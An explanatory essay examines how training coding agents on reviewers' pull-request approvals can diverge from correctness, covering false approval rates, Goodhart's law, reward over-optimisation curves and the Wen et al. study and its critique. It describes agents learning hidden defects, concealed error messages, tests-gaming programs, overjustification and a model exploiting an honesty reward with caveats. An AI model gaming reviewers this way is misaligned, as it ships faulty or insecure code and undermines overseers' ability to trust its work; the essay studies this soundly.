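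Reviewers who distrust AI may also close a pull request without giving that as the reason, but an experiment can test more directly whether distrust affects their judgement. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels giving the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings, but they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label said the author was junior.

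Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company that did find a penalty for using AI, but only among reviewers who hadn't adopted it. The label in Butler and colleagues' own study described a person who had used AI as a tool, and reviewers may react differently when an agent has worked alone. An older experiment the paper also cites found that engineers rejected patches more often when a machine had supposedly written them.

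Other studies attribute rejections to the code more often than Nakashima and colleagues do. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected agent pull requests. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them, and 23% duplicated other work. Automated builds or tests had failed in 17%, and the implementation was wrong or incomplete in about 6%. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and attributed 36% to clear failures by the agent and 31% to workflow issues, such as duplicates and inactivity. They found no visible reason for the remaining 33%.

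Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Peralta and colleagues left out pull requests with no human comments, and they treated failing checks as the agent's fault even if no reviewer mentioned them. If abandoned pull requests are also left out of Ehsani and colleagues' sample, the share with faulty code or failing checks rises from 22% to 40%, close to the 36% that Peralta and colleagues found. So bad code probably explains a substantial minority of rejections when somebody has engaged with the pull request. It explains a smaller share when the dataset includes everything people closed.

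Smaller studies also suggest that pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, among 306 rejected bug fixes, the most common problem was that the fix had become less relevant over time, followed by poor implementation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes only 4.4% of 92 rejections of Claude Code pull requests to a poor technical approach or poor code.

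Approval also depends on the type of task. Across 33,596 agent pull requests, Ehsani and colleagues found merge rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. If a company trains only on merged work, documentation will make up a larger share of the training data than of the agent's work. Comparing attempts at the same task would avoid this problem, but developers rarely judge more than one attempt.

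### What an approval can miss

The false approval rate is the share of wrong programs that a reviewer accepts as correct. False approvals are more worrying than unfair rejections because they reward the agent for code that doesn't work or isn't safe. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant faults in a program and count how many reviewers point them out.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them working developers, about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Eighty people got a version open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data. The other 66 got a version that failed to reject negative numbers, which an employee could exploit. Both faults have the same basic cause: the program trusts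 its input. Yet 65% of the first group found the fault, compared with only 21% of the second.

The researchers then told everyone who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the missing check. The other 60 never found the vulnerability in their version. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug affecting an unusual case. Of the 146 participants, 76 found it, so they hadn't ignored the task as a group, but about half missed a fault of the kind that reviewers normally look for.

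*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what to look for. The researchers showed 150 people a 160-line feature for registering users on a website. If a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can easily break. The researchers told participants to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so they had roughly the same assurance as someone reviewing an agent's pull request that has passed its automated checks.

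| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review the code for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |

Giving reviewers a security checklist in addition to the security instruction made no significant difference. Reviewers without the instruction often said they had been thinking about other things, such as structure and readability, or didn't know enough about security. One had assumed that "some separate security assessment" would cover security.

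Neither experiment measured the false approval rate itself, because a reviewer who missed the password leak might have rejected the code for another reason. The participants were also volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and a maintainer who knows the project might do better. On the other hand, the researchers removed people who skimmed the code or didn't take part properly, and real reviewers sometimes skim. They also chose faults that a reviewer could find from the visible code alone, whereas the nightly job in the invoice example was in a file the developer never opened.

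Even some Microsoft engineers put little effort into their reviews in Butler and colleagues' experiment. Some left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through.

Giving reviewers an automated review first doesn't necessarily help them find serious faults. Tufano and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. When the developers started from a review by ChatGPT, they kept 89% of its points and commented mostly on the places it had mentioned. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

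Today's models would probably write better reviews than the 2024 version of ChatGPT. But when the researchers gave developers a supposedly automated review that listed every planted fault, they also focused on the places it suggested. If an automated reviewer misses something, a person who starts from its comments may well miss it too. Many agent pull requests have reviews from both AI tools and people, and a company that trains on these reviews might wrongly treat the two as independent opinions.

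### How closely do people read agents' code?

The participants in these experiments had agreed to review the code, but Duma and colleagues found that most agent pull requests on GitHub have no recorded review. Of the 364 merged agent pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added commits before the merge. This was true of 165 of the 167 pull requests from OpenAI Codex and 11 of the 49 from Copilot. The difference may be due more to the projects than to the agents, since Peralta and colleagues saw stricter checks and more back-and-forth in some repositories than in others.

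A merge without comments might mean that somebody read the code carefully and found nothing to change, or that somebody saw the tests pass and merged it without a careful read. The two cases look identical in the data, but the first is good evidence about the code and the second is almost none.

Measures of review activity aren't enough to show how carefully reviewers examined the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. That wait doesn't show how long the reviewer then spent on the code. Time to merge has the same limitation, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found no significant difference in it between agents' and people's pull requests. Farrag cites a comparison in which people intervened in a smaller share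 of agents' pull requests than of other people's. In every group, the median pull request had no comments on specific lines.

Reviewers do seem to be more careful when a change obviously involves security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took substantially longer to review than their other pull requests and that developers merged fewer of them. The researchers had not yet checked whether the merged changes improved security. The vulnerabilities in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues were in ordinary features, a holiday system and a registration page, which might not have prompted this extra scrutiny.

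There is little evidence so far that persuasive descriptions help agents get their changes merged. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that the quality of the agent's message didn't appear to affect whether people accepted a change or how quickly they reviewed it. This is mildly reassuring, but the finding covers only the messages those agents happened to write, and an agent trained on approval might learn to write messages that are more likely to get a change accepted.

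These studies of real pull requests don't show how many faults people miss when they review an agent's work, which is the largest gap in the evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* recommends controlled and field studies of reviewers' fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Until somebody runs such studies, the best guide is the experiments on human-written code, which could understate or overstate how many faults reviewers miss in agents' code.

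### What the mistakes would teach an agent

Suppose a reviewer approves a sound patch with probability a and a faulty one with probability b. If an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, the sound patch earns a − b more on average. Rejections that have nothing to do with the code lower both probabilities. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and b from 0.3 to 0.2, the sound patch's advantage shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4. Sound patches still earn more on average, but the agent needs more examples to learn this.

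When most reviewers miss a fault, the agent gains little reward by fixing it. Suppose reviewers reject the code that wrote passwords to a log if they notice the leak, approve it if they don't, and always approve a version without it. Among reviewers with no security instructions, 32 out of 33 would approve the leaky version, so fixing the leak would raise the agent's average reward by only 0.03. Making the code slightly tidier could easily raise it more. If reviewers were told to look for security problems, fixing the leak would raise the average reward by 0.46. These figures are rough because the groups were small, but the difference is large enough that reviewers' instructions could matter more than the choice of training method.

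Pull requests that nobody reviewed do harm only if a company treats their outcomes as verdicts on the code. Recording every closed pull request as a failure will punish Devin for working on projects where nobody replied within a week, while recording every merge as a success will reward code that nobody read.

| What happened | Common causes | What the agent would learn from the label |
|---|---|---|
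| A reviewer rejected good code | Somebody else fixed the bug first, the project's plans changed, or the reviewer had unusually strict standards | Very little if the causes are random. If reviewers consistently turn down large changes, the agent learns to make small ones, even when the task needs a large one |
| A reviewer approved bad code | The reviewer was looking for other problems, lacked the relevant knowledge, or could not see the affected code | The fault is harmless, and worth repeating if it comes with something reviewers like |
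| Nobody judged the code, and the pull request closed | A time limit expired, the pull request was only an experiment, or the project was inactive | To avoid whatever it happened to do in that project, for no good reason |
| Nobody judged the code, and somebody merged it | The tests passed and the project did not require a review | To keep doing whatever passes the tests |

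## Why might training for approval pull it apart from correctness?

The reviewers who overlooked the leaked password gave an agent almost no reward for fixing the leak. Worse, training on their verdicts could reward an agent for replacing defects that reviewers would catch with defects they would miss, which would make its code look better without making it more correct.

### Quality, judgement and the trained stand-in

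*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that people often confuse when discussing training on human feedback. True quality is what the developers want, which here means code that works, including in situations nobody checked. The reviewer's judgement is what a person with limited time concludes about the code. The trained stand-in is the number that training raises, such as a reward model's score.

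Reviewers can misjudge a patch's true quality because they take shortcuts, overlook subtle faults and can't see everything the patch affects. A reward model that stands in for their judgement adds its own errors, because it has to generalise from a limited number of verdicts. For example, it might learn that patches with many tests get approved, and give a high score to a patch whose tests check nothing. It also learns the reviewers' mistakes. A company that uses the verdicts directly as rewards avoids the reward model's errors but keeps the reviewers'.

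If only the reward model overrates a patch, a reviewer can still reject it and the company will notice that something has gone wrong, but if reviewers overrate it too, nobody notices. Wen and colleagues therefore consider misleading people more harmful than exploiting a reward model. They also consider it harder to do, because the model never trains on the human judgement itself and has to find tricks that work on both people and the reward model.

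### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart happens when the measure is quality plus some noise. Picking the highest scores then partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If the errors are independent of quality and vary as much as quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, choosing a patch that scores two points above average improves quality by only one point on average.

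Extremal Goodhart happens when the measure works for ordinary cases but fails for unusual ones. Among patches written by people, more tests may be a sign of more care, but that pattern may not hold for a patch with 200 tests. In causal Goodhart, the measure and quality share a cause. Careful developers may write clear descriptions and good code, but teaching an agent to write clearer descriptions won't improve its code. Adversarial Goodhart is active manipulation of the measure, such as putting a fault where reviewers rarely look.

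The damage also depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality and still find a similar effect when extreme values of either are rare. A reward model's score usually has no limit on how much it can overrate a single patch. A yes-or-no verdict does have a limit, but it can still give good and bad code the same reward.

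### Two ways to win the same approval

Suppose reviewers approve an agent's patches at these invented rates:

| Patch | Approved |
|---|---|
| Correct | 90% |
| Has a visible defect | 10% |
| Has a hidden defect | 90% |

If an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, turning a visible defect into correct code raises the average reward by 0.8, and so does turning it into a hidden defect. The agent will therefore tend to learn whichever change is easier.

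For example, the agent's invoice patch might crash whenever a customer has no time zone on file. The agent could work out the time zone from the billing address. Or it could catch the error and print the date in the company's own time zone, which stops the crash but gives some customers the wrong date. The second change takes one line, and the same approach can be used in almost any program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with compressing many requirements into one score, because different behaviours end up with the same score and training favours the one that takes less effort.

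Suppose neither change is easier, and 20% of the agent's patches are correct, 50% have visible defects and 30% have hidden defects. The average reward is 0.5, so under GRPO both the correct patches and those with hidden defects have an average advantage of +0.4. If training makes both more likely in the same proportion until no patches have visible defects, 40% of the patches will be correct and 60% will have hidden defects. Approvals will have risen from 50% to 90%. The share of correct patches will have doubled, but so will the share with hidden defects, which reviewers usually miss.

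Training for approval can teach an agent to hide errors even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user won't see them. If the user takes the absence of visible errors as a good sign, their feedback will reward the assistant for hiding them. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes its work look better than it is, and does so more than the best possible agent would.

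### What the approval rate conceals

A company usually sees only the overall approval rate. Suppose 60 of every 100 patches are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct patches (54) and 30% of the wrong ones (12). The overall approval rate is then 66%.

Now suppose training leaves correctness unchanged but raises the false approval rate from 30% to 50%. Reviewers still approve 54 correct patches, but the number of wrong patches they approve rises to 20.

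| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 60% | 60% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 50% |
| Overall approval rate | 66% | 74% |
| Wrong patches among those approved | 18% | 27% |

The approval rate has gone up by eight points to 74%, but more than a quarter of the approved patches are now wrong. An agent that had improved from 60% to 73% correct would have reached the same approval rate if the false approval rate had stayed at 30%. At the new false approval rate, correctness could have dropped to 40% without the approval rate falling below its original 66%. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

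### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training optimises more strongly against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

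The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, it followed a slightly different one:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The number α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first formula gives a maximum improvement of 1 at a distance of 2. The improvement falls to 0.75 at a distance of 3 and to zero at 4.

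Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data also helped, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and didn't improve the score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues thought most of the decline came from extremal Goodhart, since the simple regressional errors described above can't make quality fall. They considered their models too weak for adversarial manipulation and warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

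Later work has clarified how much training a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the model may move. Once K exceeds log M, further training gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Extra data raises the limit slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √log M by only 12%. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, so a company can't expect to avoid the problem by training directly on accepted and rejected pairs.

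The curve can also take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that overrating everything by the same amount does no harm, because the proxy still ranks the options correctly. It also cites an analysis in which quality could improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows that over-optimisation can happen in code even when half the reward comes from running tests, although none of its rewards came from human approval. In its experiments, small models trained on a reward that combined test results with an automated security score. The security score came from a program that checks code against fixed rules, a learned model, the results of attacking the running code, or a combination of these. When a 3-billion-parameter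 model trained with either of the first two alone, its reward kept rising while the share of programs that passed separate tests of function and security eventually declined. Training with the attack-based score gave better results on those tests.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. The gold model stands in for the reviewer, so the curve shows the effect of the reward model's errors, not the reviewer's. If an agent exploits faults that reviewers miss, human approval may never fall. A company watching for the fall that the curve shows would then see approval rise and conclude that training was going well.

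### Why security and maintainability are more exposed

Anyone who opens an invoice can see a wrong date, but security depends on how code handles input that ordinary users never send, so neither a quick look nor a normal test will show whether it is secure. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the model Kimi-2.6 wrote to reassemble fragmented network data. All three passed every public test, but between 86% and 89% of the conclusive attacks on each one succeeded. The programs never checked for overlapping fragments, although the instructions included a rule about them. In another case, an agent revised its code to pass the tests and made it easier to attack than code written without tests. Although this happened during revision rather than training, a reward based on the same tests would have favoured the same change.

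Reviewers catch some security faults and miss others, as they did in the holiday-system experiment. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 239 defects that reviewers missed in Google's Chromium OS project, which requires code review. The two counts come from different searches, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

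Maintainability is harder to classify because reviewers comment on it more than anything else. They can see confusing names and overlong functions, and an agent trained on their verdicts may well improve these. They're less likely to notice that a patch duplicates a function in another file or will make later features harder to add. Those problems appear after approval, and somebody else often has to deal with them.

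*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a result from economics to explain why unmeasured qualities suffer. In their model, an agent divides limited effort between several kinds of quality, and training shifts effort towards the kinds the evaluation measures. Suppose two kinds matter equally and should each get half the effort, but training has left the agent with twice as much incentive to work on the measured one. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent will put 80% of its effort into the measured kind and 20% into the other.

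Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but they compare the trained agent with an ideal agent, not with the same agent before training. An agent that becomes more capable overall could write more maintainable code than before and still fall short of the ideal. They also model each kind of quality as separate, whereas in real programs a cleaner design often makes the code easier to get right.

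### When reviewers reject good code

Unfair rejections can also distort what an agent learns. Suppose the proper fix for the invoice bug touches eight files, and reviewers approve only 60% of such patches because large patches are tiring to read. They approve 80% of smaller patches that correct invoices but leave credit notes wrong. The incomplete fix earns 0.2 more reward on average, so training pushes the agent towards small patches even when they leave part of the bug unfixed.

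An agent can also learn to put too much work into looking careful. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up some real performance to make a good impression, as when an assistant fills its output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that an agent that does as well as possible by what people can see, but worse than it could by the true standard, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a simple model of how people choose. In code, overjustification might mean redundant safety checks or a long explanation of a simple change. Le and colleagues had a similar worry that repeated false alarms could push a model towards over-defensive code that works less well, so they penalised code only when running an attack produced direct evidence of a fault.

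Reviewers reject some code as a matter of taste. Learning a project's conventions is useful for an agent, and a maintainer is entitled to reject code that ignores them. But when a company combines verdicts from thousands of projects, the agent may learn the habits of whichever projects supply the most feedback and apply them to projects with different conventions.

### When the argument fails

The agent can be rewarded for code with hidden defects, but training won't necessarily produce more of them. That depends largely on how well reviewers detect faults. If reviewers approved only 30% of patches with hidden defects in the example above, hiding a visible defect would gain the agent 0.2, while fixing it would still gain 0.8. Reviewers don't have to be perfect for this to work, but being stricter with all code wouldn't help, because the agent learns from the difference between how they treat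 good and bad code. Auditing approved patches could have a similar effect if the results changed the reward.

The problem might also not appear if optimisation is weak. On Gao and colleagues' curve, early training brings real gains, and a company that fine-tunes once on approved patches may never get past that stage. This is only limited reassurance for a company that keeps training. *Embedded Agency* warns that a proxy can show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail once optimisation becomes strong enough. Collecting new reviewer verdicts during training can correct a reward model that has gone wrong, but not a fault that reviewers still don't notice.

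Finally, hidden defects may be harder to produce than correct code. Suppose the agent starts with 50% correct patches, 45% with visible defects and 5% with hidden defects. If training again favours both kinds of approved patch in the same proportion, the agent will end with 91% correct patches and 9% with hidden defects, with the same reviewers as before. This is probably closer to what happens on routine tasks, where the obvious solution is usually right. On tasks the agent can rarely solve, patches with hidden defects may be the only ones it can produce that reviewers will approve, and these tasks are often the hardest to review.

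## Has training for approval been shown to make wrong code more convincing?

One experiment suggests that training for approval can make wrong code more convincing. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward that imitated how people check programs. After the training, real people approved more of the model's programs, although hardly any more were correct. But the reward came from a simulated reviewer, so the experiment did not directly test training on real approvals, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

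### A simulated reviewer

The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with written descriptions, reference solutions and an average of 34 tests per puzzle. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to copy reference solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 puzzles. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle.

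The researchers didn't have the large set of human verdicts on programs needed to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people checked programs. People often wrote a few small tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't. The simplest tests were the ones that the model's programs had passed most often before reinforcement learning.

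In a later comparison, this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human evaluators' verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Different people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the simulated reviewer agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. The human verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49, so they followed the two simple tests more closely than they followed correctness.

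For the main experiment, the researchers hired 20 evaluators, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They dropped those who cheated or were careless in a trial round, which left ten. Each evaluator had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. The web page blocked copying to stop evaluators from pasting the code into ChatGPT. A confident verdict earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. Evaluators didn't know whether a program came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and never saw the same puzzle twice.

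The table gives the results for 250 puzzles. It also includes the other half of the study, in which models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, because most of the published criticism is about that half.

| | Programming | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +14.3 points | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
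| Evaluation errors | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False approvals | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The false approval rates cover only the tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both rates are based on wrong answers to the same tasks. On the programming tasks, evaluators accepted fewer than a third of the wrong answers before training and almost half afterwards.

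Approvals and evaluation errors rose by almost the same amount in the programming task. If correctness doesn't change, each extra approval adds an error when the program is wrong and removes one when it is correct. Nearly all of the net increase in approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs.

The evaluators still had some doubts. After the model was trained, they mostly rated the additional wrong programs as 75% likely to be correct, not 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the evaluators knew the puzzles were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. A reviewer with similar doubts would still have to decide whether or not to merge the code.

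### How the wrong programs passed

Before reinforcement learning, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests, usually three to five, even though the model had never seen them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test. A simpler possible explanation is that the reward favoured programs that work on simple inputs, which are the ones people try.

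The trained model's wrong programs weren't necessarily closer to being right. The paper gives four examples in which both versions of the model got a puzzle wrong, and reports the share of the full test set that each program passed. The trained model's program passed more tests in two examples and far fewer in the other two (27% against 58%, and 33% against 58%). In those last two, it misled the evaluator because it passed every test the evaluator had written.

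The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers divide code into, and more complex control flow, meaning more branches and loops. In one example, the original model's program had its main logic in a function called `check`, where an evaluator could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which training had prepared the model to pass.

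Finally, the trained model made fewer of the errors that people look for first. In one puzzle, each customer in a cinema queue holds a 25, 50 or 100 rouble note. A ticket costs 25 roubles, and the program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The original program read entries one and two places back in the queue without checking that they existed, and the evaluator spotted the error easily. The trained model's program avoided that mistake and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, but it was still wrong.

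The loss of readability is the change least likely to carry over to code review. The reward in this experiment did not favour readable code, but real reviewers would probably push an agent towards tidier code. Mistakes were easier to find in tidier code in this experiment. The other two changes seem more likely to carry over, since reviewers of every kind try simple cases and look for familiar errors.

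### Was it the reward?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would have made the programs harder to judge whatever the reward. They trained another copy of the model with a reward of 1 only for programs that passed every test, and had people judge its work on 160 of the 250 puzzles. This model wrote more correct programs, and its false approval rate rose much less than that of the model trained on two tests. The evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the weak reward caused the problem.

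The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they weren't simply putting in less effort.

The error rate rose for nine of the ten evaluators, so the result doesn't depend on one or two gullible students. If training had made no difference and each evaluator's error rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would have risen only about 1% of the time. The researchers' own test, which also takes the size of each change into account, gave p = 0.049, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if training had no effect on average. This is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the statistical evidence is weaker than the large percentages suggest. The p-value was 0.003 for each of the question-answering experiments, which had more evaluators.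 These tests don't show whether a second training run would have produced a similar model.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs when it saw a secret trigger, and a simple classifier reading that model's internal activity could identify the flawed programs almost perfectly. A similar classifier did little better than guessing on the model trained with the simulated reviewer. One possible reason is that this model had only learned to write the kind of programs that earned the reward, and had no internal record of having done anything wrong. If so, a company can't count on methods developed to detect deliberate sabotage to find this problem.

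### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) make the main published criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which they examined the study's code and reran part of it. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that faults in the set-up probably exaggerated the effect, so the study doesn't support its claim to show what happens under ordinary training.

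The critics' most serious findings concern the questions about stories. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the model. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main thing left to learn was how to argue persuasively.

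Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both, replaced the original model with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to roughly chance. Even then, they didn't see reward rise while accuracy fell, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original result. They tested only one of the two reward models and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

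According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. It's reasonable to study evaluators with limited information, but the original paper didn't mention the shortened stories, and depriving an agent of information it needs to do the task is a different problem from limiting what a reviewer can check.

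The programming half has milder versions of the same faults. During reinforcement learning, the training code cut off the end of about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues point out that the token limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code, which people find harder to read. A model given only part of a description may also learn to handle only the simple cases.

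These faults probably don't explain the whole programming result. The model rewarded for passing every test probably had the same limits, yet it still learned to write more correct programs and misled people much less. The critics tested the programming model before reinforcement learning, when it solved 35% of the puzzles, but they didn't retrain it. The programming result therefore stands, but it hasn't been independently replicated and its exact size isn't reliable.

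### From puzzles to pull requests

Even if the percentages were exact, they would describe the effect of a reward based on two tests. How well they apply to approval by real reviewers depends on how closely that reward matches a reviewer's judgment. The reward correlates with human verdicts, which is encouraging, but training changes the programs, and a person might react to those changes when two fixed tests don't. A reviewer who gets tired of unreadable code can start rejecting it, and training on the new verdicts would then teach the agent to stop writing it.

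However, students with only ten minutes are not the only people who rely on a few passing tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A company that trained on those developers' verdicts would be using a signal closer to the simulated reviewer's than it might expect.

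The tasks are less realistic than reviewing a pull request. An APPS puzzle has a complete description and a short, single-program answer, and the evaluator only has to decide whether it's right. In a pull request, a fault may also lie in files the reviewer never opens. But professional reviewers know their projects, have automated checks and can ask the author questions, all of which could help them catch more faults. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

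The model is also old and small by current standards. A current agent would solve many of these puzzles correctly, so it would produce fewer wrong programs that could mislead a reviewer. Its remaining errors would probably come from harder tasks and be more difficult to spot. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it used only one model size.

A more direct test would train a coding agent on professional reviewers' verdicts on changes to real repositories, and compare false approvals before and after training. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though one may exist. Recent work tends to use automated graders instead. For example, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, using rewards from a grader that the models could fool and a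 separate, stricter grader for auditing. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much of the apparent success is false, but not whether a person would have accepted the same code.

A study of real reviewers would also have to account for changes in the reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people became more likely to approve agents' pull requests as they reviewed more of them. The approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. That is almost the same as the increase in the programming experiment, although this study didn't train the agents. The pull requests hadn't become smaller. Approval of people's pull requests fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. In models fitted separately to 343 reviewers, approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly changed with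 the date, which makes it less likely that better agents explain the trend.

A company that saw approvals rise after an update couldn't assume that the update was responsible. Reviewers may have become less careful, or learned which tasks to give an agent and which warning signs matter. The company would need to compare the old and new agents at the same time, with reviewers who didn't know which was which, as Wen and colleagues did.

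### Does learning to satisfy a grader spread?

An agent might learn to hide certain kinds of fault. A broader worry is that it might learn to work out who is judging it and what they want, and then do the same on tasks where nobody rewarded it for this. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, meaning that the model forms some idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The model in the programming experiment didn't need any idea of its grader, because it could have earned its reward just by learning which kinds of program tend to score well.

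Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest sign of the broader habit in a commercial model. While training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that never had. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

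This is close to what training for approval might produce, although the post doesn't report that the notes made wrong code more convincing or that human verdicts were involved. The notes were also easy to see, and an agent that learned to address the reviewer less openly would be harder to catch.

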